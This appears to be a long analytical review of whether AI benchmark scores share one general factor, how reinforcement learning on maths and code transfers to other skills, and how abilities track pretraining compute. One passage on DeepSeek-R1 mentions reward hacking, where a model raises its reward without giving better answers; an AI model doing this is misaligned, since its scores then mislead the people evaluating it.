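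The published second eigenvalues for the smallest samples are too high. The eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks must add up to 4. In the last era, the first component has 64% of the variance and therefore an eigenvalue of 2.56, and adding the published second eigenvalue of 1.88 gives 4.44. The software probably divided by $n$ when it standardised the scores and by $n-1$ when it calculated the variances, which multiplies every eigenvalue by $n/(n-1)$, or 4/3 for four models and 3/2 for three. For the two middle eras, the eigenvalues in Krakauer's appendix are smaller than those in the main text by this factor.

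After the correction, the second eigenvalue for the earliest era drops below 1. The one for the last era is still 1.41, but that isn't unusual for such a small sample. In an appendix, Krakauer shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and records the resulting eigenvalues. With 22 models, the second eigenvalue is above 1.30 in 5% of the shuffles. With eight models the 5% threshold is 1.48, and with seven it is 1.51, so it would probably be higher still with four. The test is rather strict, because a strong general factor leaves less variance for a second component than unrelated benchmarks would. Krakauer says that the test can't be applied to four models and calls the second factor "suggestive".

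The mean correlation of 0.43 is equally uncertain. Averaging the correlations from six pairs of benchmarks reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to, because all six are calculated from the same four models.

The four models include the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, but also DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model.

Even if the fall in the correlations is real, reasoning training may not have caused it. By late 2024, leading models scored around 90% or more on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, which left little room for their scores to differ. The four models were also probably close in general ability, since o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 tie at the top of Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale, while the scores of models from 2023 and early 2024 start at 0. Range restriction alone would lower the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.43 if general ability varied 29% as much among the newer models as among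 the older ones.

Krakauer interprets the second component as separating benchmarks that test "depth of search" (MATH and GPQA) from those that test "breadth of recall" (the others). But GPQA wasn't one of the four benchmarks in this analysis, so that interpretation goes beyond the data.

### A decline that began too early

More data supports the fall between early 2024 and mid-2024. Krakauer added GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark and found that the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the two eras, with seven models in each. Reasoning models can't explain this fall, because OpenAI released o1-preview only at the end of the later era.

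The apparent change in factor structure may not be real. A shared time trend could have raised all the correlations more in the earlier era, which lasted 13 months, than in the later one, which lasted six. MATH scores in this dataset rose by 34 points a year on average, so the trend would have added about 37 points over the earlier era and only about 17 over the later one. Krakauer argues that a time trend can't be responsible because there is almost no trend within a six-month era, but that doesn't rule out a trend in the longer era. The difference could also be chance. If one pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven others, a gap at least that large would arise about four times in ten even if the underlying correlation had not changed.

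Krakauer has three other pieces of evidence for a change over time, and none of them points clearly to reasoning models.

The first component's share declines a little as models are added to a single sample in order of release. On the four-benchmark set, it peaked at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus and ended at 93.3%, never falling below 90%. A test for the point of greatest change put it in early 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. The test's p-value was 0.004, but Krakauer warns that this is hard to interpret because consecutive samples share all but one of their models. The high final share isn't good evidence of stability because, as Krakauer points out, the older models stay in the sample and can hide a late decline.

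Krakauer also emphasizes the 6.4-degree turn in the first component when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, calling it "the Great Rotation" and attributing it to reasoning and tool use. Most of the turn may reflect one unusual model, though DeepSeek trained V3 partly on output from an early version of R1, so reasoning training may have influenced it indirectly. The effects of other models don't suggest that reasoning caused the turn. Removing GPT-4, from 2023, turns the component by 3.35 degrees, compared with 3.16 for DeepSeek R1 and less than 3 for o1-preview.

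Finally, Krakauer reports that the effective number of dimensions in the five-benchmark set rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. This measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.900^2+0.066^2+0.019^2+0.009^2+0.006^2} \approx 1.23$$

Krakauer's published shares for the complete sample give 1.23, so the figure of 1.9 can't describe the same data. It may come from an earlier version with fewer models.

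### The reasoning and execution clusters

Krakauer then removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. In the remaining scores, MATH and GPQA Diamond had a correlation of 0.59, and Krakauer calls them a reasoning cluster. GSM8K and HumanEval, with a correlation of 0.53, form an execution cluster. Benchmarks from different clusters had strong negative correlations, such as −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. MMLU belonged to neither cluster.

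Seven of the ten leftover correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Removing the first component forces most of these correlations to be negative, so they don't support Krakauer's conclusion that, beneath the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own general level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. If five benchmarks correlated equally and had nothing else in common, every leftover correlation would be exactly $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$.

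The clusters themselves are better supported, because they also appear without this step. After Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark's scores, GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA at only 0.47. All ten correlations were still positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

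It is less clear that the clusters represent reasoning and execution. GSM8K and MATH are both maths tests, yet they fall into different clusters. The clusters may instead reflect difficulty, since GSM8K and HumanEval are both fairly easy, while MATH and GPQA are harder. Easy tests separate weak models from middling ones, and hard tests separate middling models from strong ones. Two easy tests can therefore correlate better with each other than with a hard test, even if all three measure the same ability. Krakauer used raw percentages, which do not correct for this effect. Converting the scores with an S-shaped curve first, as the ECI does, would reduce it.

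A more specific explanation for MMLU's isolation is that its total score mostly reflects recall of facts. Paquin and Jain (2026) found this in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* by analysing the answers of 1,000 openly available models to 14,042 MMLU questions. The ranking by total score followed accuracy on non-science subjects more closely than accuracy on science and maths. Using the total score to pick the 50 best models for work that needs a lot of reasoning would leave out about 22% of the models that would be picked using the science and maths questions.

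The clusters may also have changed over time. Krakauer found that the leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.13 among models from mid-2024. The difference is borderline by a standard test (p ≈ 0.04), and it may well be due to chance because it is the largest change Krakauer reports among ten pairs. This change also came before reasoning models.

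In a set of six benchmarks, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.04, and HumanEval's weight on the first component was 0.20, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the knowledge-heavy tests. This is weak evidence of a split between knowledge and code, because only nine models had all six scores and HumanEval was close to its ceiling, which is enough to explain why it had stopped correlating with a harder test. Krakauer suggests that models now leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters, which frees their own capacity for broader reasoning, but developers had designed these benchmarks for models without tools.

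### A faster rise in scores

Reasoning models did change how fast scores rose. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score increased by 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Comparing models that share pretraining makes it easier to attribute the jump to reasoning. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for DeepSeek V3. The reasoning version of Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3-235B scored 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the non-reasoning version released that month. In both pairs, the gain equals about a year of progress among non-reasoning models.

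This is strong evidence that the level changed, but the ECI can't show whether the factor structure also changed, because it reduces any mixture of gains to one number.

### The second component in Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI's PCA is better suited to finding a reasoning factor, because it included only benchmarks from 2023 or later, which were harder for leading models, and only models with at least eight scores. Its first component explained about half of the variance, compared with 90% in Krakauer's analysis, but Epoch AI's benchmarks include video, computer use and games, while Krakauer's five are all text. Using more benchmarks also lowers the first component's share. If benchmarks correlate at 0.5 on average, the first component explains 60% of the variance with five benchmarks and 52% with thirty.

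The second component was only borderline significant in a comparison with random data. Its weights were positive for benchmarks that test models as agents, such as The Agent Company (tasks in a simulated office), OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) and the game Factorio. They were negative for two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness", after the models that scored highest on it. The table lists the highest- and lowest-scoring models in Epoch AI's order and adds whether each one reasons at length before answering.

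| Most "Claude-y" | Reasoning? | Least "Claude-y" | Reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | No | GPT-5 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | No | GPT-4o mini | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | GPT-4o (November 2024) | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Optional | GPT-4o (August 2024) | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Optional | o4-mini | Yes |

The second dimension separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's much better than it separates reasoning models from ordinary ones. GPT-5 and o4-mini are at the same end of the scale as GPT-4o, and the Claude models from before and after the introduction of reasoning training are together at the other end. If reasoning training had been the main source of this dimension, GPT-5 and o4-mini would be far from GPT-4o.

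Epoch AI could have missed a weak reasoning factor, though a strong one should still have shown up. It filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which makes the existing pattern look stronger. It also used each model's best score across its reasoning settings, which removes the comparison between the same model with and without long reasoning.

Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks don't suggest a split either. If reasoning training had separated maths and coding from everything else, scores should correlate much less between fields than within them. Epoch AI found only a small gap, with median correlations of 0.68 between fields and 0.79 within them. But those figures pool old and new models, which Epoch AI notes helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five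 models in common. Correlations among models from 2025 and 2026 alone would answer the question, but they haven't been published.

### One factor in newer benchmarks

Haznitrama and colleagues come closest to such an analysis. Their single factor had high loadings on very different kinds of recent test:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.93 |
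| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 0.87 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.86 |
| Terminal Bench | Working as an agent on a command line | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 0.83 |

The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.73 between AIME 2025 and Terminal Bench, two tests with little content in common. This counts against a separate reasoning factor, which ought to be visible on AIME 2025 because reasoning models improved most on tests of that kind.

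Artificial Analysis, which supplied the scores, tests both reasoning and non-reasoning models. If the sample included many of each, as seems likely, a selective effect of reasoning training should have shown up as an extra factor, but none appeared. However, the analysis didn't estimate loadings separately for the two groups, so it can't show that the loadings are equal.

### Maths and software scores in late 2026

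Newer models still have different strengths, some of which show up on Epoch AI's separate scales for maths and software engineering. According to the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, these scales use the same units as the general index, so a maths score of 160 means that the model does as well on maths benchmarks as you'd expect from a model with a general score of 160. A model gets a score for a field only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

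Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports the scores of two leading models:

| Model | General ECI | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra had the highest maths score of any model so far, but it was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The six-point gap between Astra's maths and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. Using Astra's maths score instead of its general score, a difference of four points, would change the forecast for a maths benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI by up to 21 percentage points.

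Small gaps like these are uncertain, though. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the general scores of recent leading models extend about three points in each direction, and scores based on fewer benchmarks are probably less precise. The scores also change as new results come in. Fable 5.1's general score was 164 in Lee's comparison but 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a change as large as its original gap to Astra.

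Epoch AI's second component contrasted Claude models, which did better on agent tasks, with OpenAI's models, which did better on hard maths. The same contrast appeared between two models released much later, which makes it more likely that the component reflects a lasting difference between developers. Both newer models reason at length, so reasoning training alone can't explain the difference between them.

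Successive models from one developer can differ in this way too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the analysis in long knowledge-work projects but worse at presenting the results.

### Replacing one scale with four

Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, kept a single capability scale in the Bayesian version of the index. A separate extension of that model, from August 2026, gives each model four abilities instead. In essence, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is:

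$$c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is the model's level on ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $c_b$ is the score from guessing. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can offset weakness in another.

The four scales correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four-scale version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did, but at least some of the improvement comes from including groups of people in the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, and a single scale can't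 describe both. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that AI models have four separate abilities.

The four scales also depend on strong assumptions, because only about 6% of the possible scores exist. Without those assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. For consistent results, the analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption builds in some of the joint improvement that the analysis might otherwise have tested.

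The scale for older question-answering tests shows why this statistical model can't settle whether reasoning models changed the factor structure. The scale's main benchmarks were last run on AI models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the placement of today's models is based on the statistical model's assumptions rather than on scores. The scale separates AI models by era partly because nobody ran those tests on the newer ones.

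A more direct test is possible because several developers offer the same model with and without extended reasoning. If researchers ran a few dozen such pairs on a common set of unsaturated benchmarks, they could estimate the loadings and intercepts in each condition while holding pretraining constant. This would isolate the effect of reasoning before answering, but not the full effect of reasoning training, because a model trained to reason may differ from one that was not, even when it answers immediately. For now, the evidence suggests that a general factor survived the arrival of reasoning models, with smaller, fairly persistent differences between developers. The evidence is too coarse to rule out moderate changes in particular benchmarks' loadings.

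## How far do gains from reinforcement learning on math and code spread to other skills?

Reinforcement learning on maths and code usually also improves other tasks that benefit from written step-by-step reasoning, such as science questions. It improves instruction following and writing much less. Some of the apparent improvement on other tasks comes from models learning to format their answers so the grader can read them.

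### How RLVR works

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model goes through four steps for each training question:

1. The model writes 16 answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group and calculates an "advantage":

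$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model keep the changes small.

This version of RLVR is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73.

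| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore gets a strong push. But if every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 times in 85% of groups. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following a required layout, which the table leaves out.)

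Developers started with maths and code because reinforcement learning needs a huge number of checked answers, and a program can check answers in those subjects quickly. DeepSeek's first model trained this way, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent a minute checking each would need about 44 working years.

### What changed between DeepSeek's base model and R1

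DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. To make R1, it started again from the same base with a small round of instruction tuning, then RLVR, then more instruction tuning, and finally a mixture of checkable and preference-based rewards. The stages offer two before-and-after comparisons for RLVR:

| Skill | Benchmark | Base model | R1-Zero | R1 before RLVR | R1 after RLVR | Finished R1 |
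|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | – | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA | 20.1 | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 58.6 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Writing and other open-ended requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | – | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

Factual recall rose by about ten points in both comparisons. Training on maths and code is unlikely to have taught the model new facts of the kind SimpleQA covers, so reasoning step by step probably helped it retrieve or check what it already knew. The gain was less clear in Chinese. On a similar test in that language, the finished R1 scored 63.7, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 68.0.

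R1 also improved at practical programming. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.6 to 44.6 during the RLVR stage, although DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

Instruction following fell by 12 points in R1-Zero and barely changed during R1's RLVR stage. In that stage, scores for open-ended answers rose by about six points on AlpacaEval but fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on Arena-Hard, which also tests user preferences. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of DeepSeek's report, concluded that reinforcement learning on reasoning had limited influence on benchmarks of user preference. Most of R1's gains in instruction following and writing came in later stages.

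### Rewards for answers that a program can't check

A program can't check whether a short story is good, so for R1's last training stage, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using DeepSeek-V3 to pick the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without giving better answers.

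In that stage, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the judge's preferences, so some of the Arena-Hard gain may be specific to that test.

Developers can also extend automatic checking to new tasks. An AI judge can compare a short answer with a known correct one. DeepSeek found this reliable for a phrase or a sentence but not for long pieces of writing. A program can also check whether a response follows instructions like those in IFEval. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that went through reinforcement learning with separate rewards for maths, code, instruction following and general tasks. Preference-based rewards also remain in use. Amazon's 2026 recipe, described in the first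 section, ends with RLHF.

### Maths training with everything else held constant

Developers' reports can't isolate the effect of maths training, because models like R1 also practised code and logic. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 maths problems and nothing else. One copy had reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Another had supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. They then tested both on 12 benchmarks, including these nine:

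| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA | Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
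| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score on all 12 tests. The average gain was 26 points on the four maths tests, 21 on the four other reasoning tests and 8 on the four that need little reasoning. But much of the gain outside maths came from ACPBench and CoQA, and the base model scored only about 10% on each. ACPBench has yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the base model's 10.7% is worse than guessing, and it was probably failing to give answers in a readable form. Without these two tests, the average gain falls to about 10 points on the other reasoning tests and 4 on the tests that need little reasoning.

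Huan and colleagues also calculated a transferability index, which divides a model's average percentage gain on other tests by its average percentage gain in maths. For tests that need little reasoning, the reinforcement learning model's index was 29%. Without CoQA it would be about 5%, because the model's CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%.

Fine-tuning produced nearly the same gain on AIME 2024 as reinforcement learning but lowered many other scores. Some of this drop may also come from answer format, since HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement and 2.3% is far worse than guessing. Huan and colleagues attribute the drop to imitation changing the model more than reinforcement learning does. They measured how far each kind of training moved the model's next-token probabilities on IFEval, using the KL divergence (0 means no change). The divergence was 0.019 for reinforcement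 learning and 0.283 for a version fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, while imitation pushes it towards another model's wording.

The experiment used one base model and one set of problems. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, but those models also differ in other ways.

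Adding more maths and code during the last part of pretraining can also weaken other skills. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared a balanced mixture of text with one dominated by maths, code and reasoning. The second mixture led to a higher score in maths (60.8, compared with 57.3) but a lower one on question answering (65.9, compared with 73.1). However, it contained no question-answering data, which may explain the lower score.

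### Better reasoning or better formatting?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the internal activity of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters as it trained on maths. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of "features", many of which a person can interpret. They trained one autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

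Only about ten features changed substantially in 600 steps. The ones that grew stronger responded to things like paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the marks around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem became weaker.

Du and colleagues graded every answer twice to separate reasoning from presentation. The strict grade required a correct answer inside the markers that training rewarded, and the lenient grade required only a correct answer.

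| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After the short run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy hardly changed. Du and colleagues got about the same result without reinforcement learning by artificially strengthening the formatting features in the starting model.

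Lenient accuracy rose noticeably only in a longer run, from 30.0% for the starting model to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps on the same test. Even this gain is uncertain, because the published figures are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, for which a simple comparison gives p ≈ 0.08.

Better formatting can also be mistaken for transfer. Training on GSM8K's grade-school problems raised the strict score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by 13 points, but raised the lenient score by only 3.

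On an easy test, a few worked examples in the prompt can raise a model's score almost as much as reinforcement learning does. On GSM8K, the examples raised the starting model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Formatting and familiarity with the task therefore explain less of the gain on harder problems. Larger models might also gain more in reasoning, since they usually have more existing ability to build on.

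### Single skills and longer tasks

Training on one step of a task may not help with the whole task. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using exercises on data structures such as lists and search trees. Some models were trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations in which each step depended on earlier ones. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

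Models that practised single operations got better at them but improved little on sequences, while models that practised sequences improved on both. The difference was largest on tasks that required combining the results of separate branches. On these tasks, all the models performed each operation almost perfectly, but those trained on single operations soon scored nearly zero on the full task as it got longer.

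Errors accumulate over a long task, which explains part of the difference. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps fails 26% of 30-step tasks. Sequences also contain situations that never arise in single-step practice, such as switching from insertion to deletion.

He and colleagues found only modest gains on tasks that required new skills, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree. In a small trial with software tools, training on requests that needed one tool call also transferred poorly to requests that needed several. Success on a short coding exercise may therefore be a poor guide to success on a long agent task, even when the two seem to need the same skills.

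### Does reinforcement learning draw out old abilities or build new ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

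Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and training raises that chance to 90% on four-fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its working on 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Similarly, Du and colleagues looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model had solved only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each.

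This is plausible because GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. But this limit isn't permanent. If training on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from almost zero to a few percent, the hard problem starts to provide useful rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum, can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Du and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that prolonged training expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about the models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, but it can't show what much longer training can do for a leading model.

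The distinction also becomes less useful for long tasks. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 98%. The model could already do every step, so in one sense it has gained no new ability. But its chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake rises to 13% from about one in five billion, which is so low that the base model would not have finished in any realistic number of attempts.

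Evidence from models' internal states doesn't settle the question either. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from a model's internal state before it had written anything. On a multiple-choice version of MATH, further training of the base model raised the classifier's accuracy by at most 12 points and the accuracy of the model's written answers by up to 54, so most of the improvement happens while the model works through the problem. The base model had some information about the answer before it started writing, which fits the view that training draws out existing ability. But the classifier was right only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the model still had to work out most of the solution.

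### What each view implies for the correlations

If RLVR draws out existing abilities, a model's score after training depends heavily on what its base model could already do. Models with similar training would keep roughly the same ranking, and the old correlations among maths and code benchmarks could persist. But maths and code scores would increase more than scores on other tests, which would raise the intercepts for maths and code benchmarks. If some models in a sample had much more RLVR than others, that difference could also look like an extra factor.

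If RLVR instead builds new abilities that generalise widely, the gains should be roughly proportional to the factor loadings, and old forecasts would keep working even for untrained skills. New abilities might be narrow, though, and training could also produce broad gains by strengthening an ability the model already has. For example, a base model might already check its work sometimes, and making that habit reliable could help with many kinds of task. The pattern of gains therefore matters more to a forecaster than whether the ability is new.

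A rise in the general factor alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern that Huan and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning on maths raised AIME 2025 scores by 28.7 points and IFEval scores by 0.8. In Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, AIME 2025 and an instruction-following test similar to IFEval had almost equal loadings on the general factor (0.87 and 0.86), so a rise in that factor should improve AIME and IFEval scores by about the same number of standard deviations. The gains would fit only if AIME scores varied about 36 times as much across models as IFEval scores, which is implausible even if the IFEval gain is off by a few points. The gains in science and programming suggest that some broader ability also improved, but maths scores rose by much more than that ability can explain.

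This seems to conflict with the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found in newer benchmarks, but their data came from finished models. R1-Zero, whose only post-training was RLVR, scored 46.6 on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, while the finished R1 scored 83.3 after DeepSeek had also trained it on other kinds of tasks. If most developers add similar stages, maths and instruction-following scores can still rise together across finished models even when training on one skill does little for the other.

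## Do different abilities follow pretraining compute and post-training compute?

According to the two-axis hypothesis, a model's knowledge depends on its pretraining compute and its reasoning depends on its post-training compute. The evidence supports the claim about knowledge fairly well. But reasoning depends on both kinds of compute, largely because post-training works better on a model with stronger pretraining.

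If the hypothesis were right, the factor structure would depend on how developers divide compute between pretraining and post-training. Suppose every knowledge benchmark correlates at 0.9 with pretraining compute, every reasoning benchmark correlates at 0.9 with post-training compute, and nothing else links the two sets of benchmarks. If developers who use a lot of one kind of compute also use a lot of the other, and the two correlate at 0.9, a knowledge test and a reasoning test will correlate at 0.73, and a single factor will describe both well. If the two kinds of compute correlate at only 0.3, the tests will correlate at 0.24, and an analyst will find two factors.

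### What score can a pretraining budget reach?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can expect after post-training, given the compute used to train the base model. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and ran their own tests on another 2,400 openly available models, some released as late as March 2026.

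The upper boundary for each benchmark is an estimate of the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute don't exceed. The highest score wasn't used because one odd model can determine it. For example, a fine-tune of Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model built on that base scored 36%.

The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C)$$

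Here $C$ is pretraining compute, $y_0$ is the floor, $L$ is the height of the rise, and $\beta$ can't be negative, so the curve never falls. The fit penalises errors unequally to put the curve near the top of the data. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the penalty and a model one point below adds only 0.02, so about 49 models lie below the curve for each one above.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
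|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Large | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Large | Kept rising |
| BBH | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

To get the last column, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering the next three quarters. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. If the old boundary still held, 98% of the new models would fall below it. On the four stable benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models scored above the old boundary.

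The two-point margin is not very demanding, because the share can't exceed 100% and even a boundary that is far too high misses by only two points. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed by 2.2 points on average, and a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The check on newer models is more convincing. The old boundaries mostly remained above the best scores of models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

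BBH and MuSR test reasoning, yet they were stable, as was MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. The scoring method may explain this. On the four stable benchmarks, the leaderboard's software picks the answer option the model gives the highest probability. The model never writes any working, so training it to reason in writing can hardly help. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the model writes a full response. When Huan and colleagues' model could write out its working, reinforcement learning on maths raised its GPQA Diamond score by 15 points. We can therefore infer little from the stable boundaries about how well models reason when they can write out their working.

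### The ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the attainable score depends on model size and release date:

| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable with 13 billion parameters, earliest models | 3% | 15% |
| Attainable with 13 billion parameters, latest models | 94% | 52% |
| Effect of size among the latest models (log-odds per unit of log size) | 0.76 | 0.47 |

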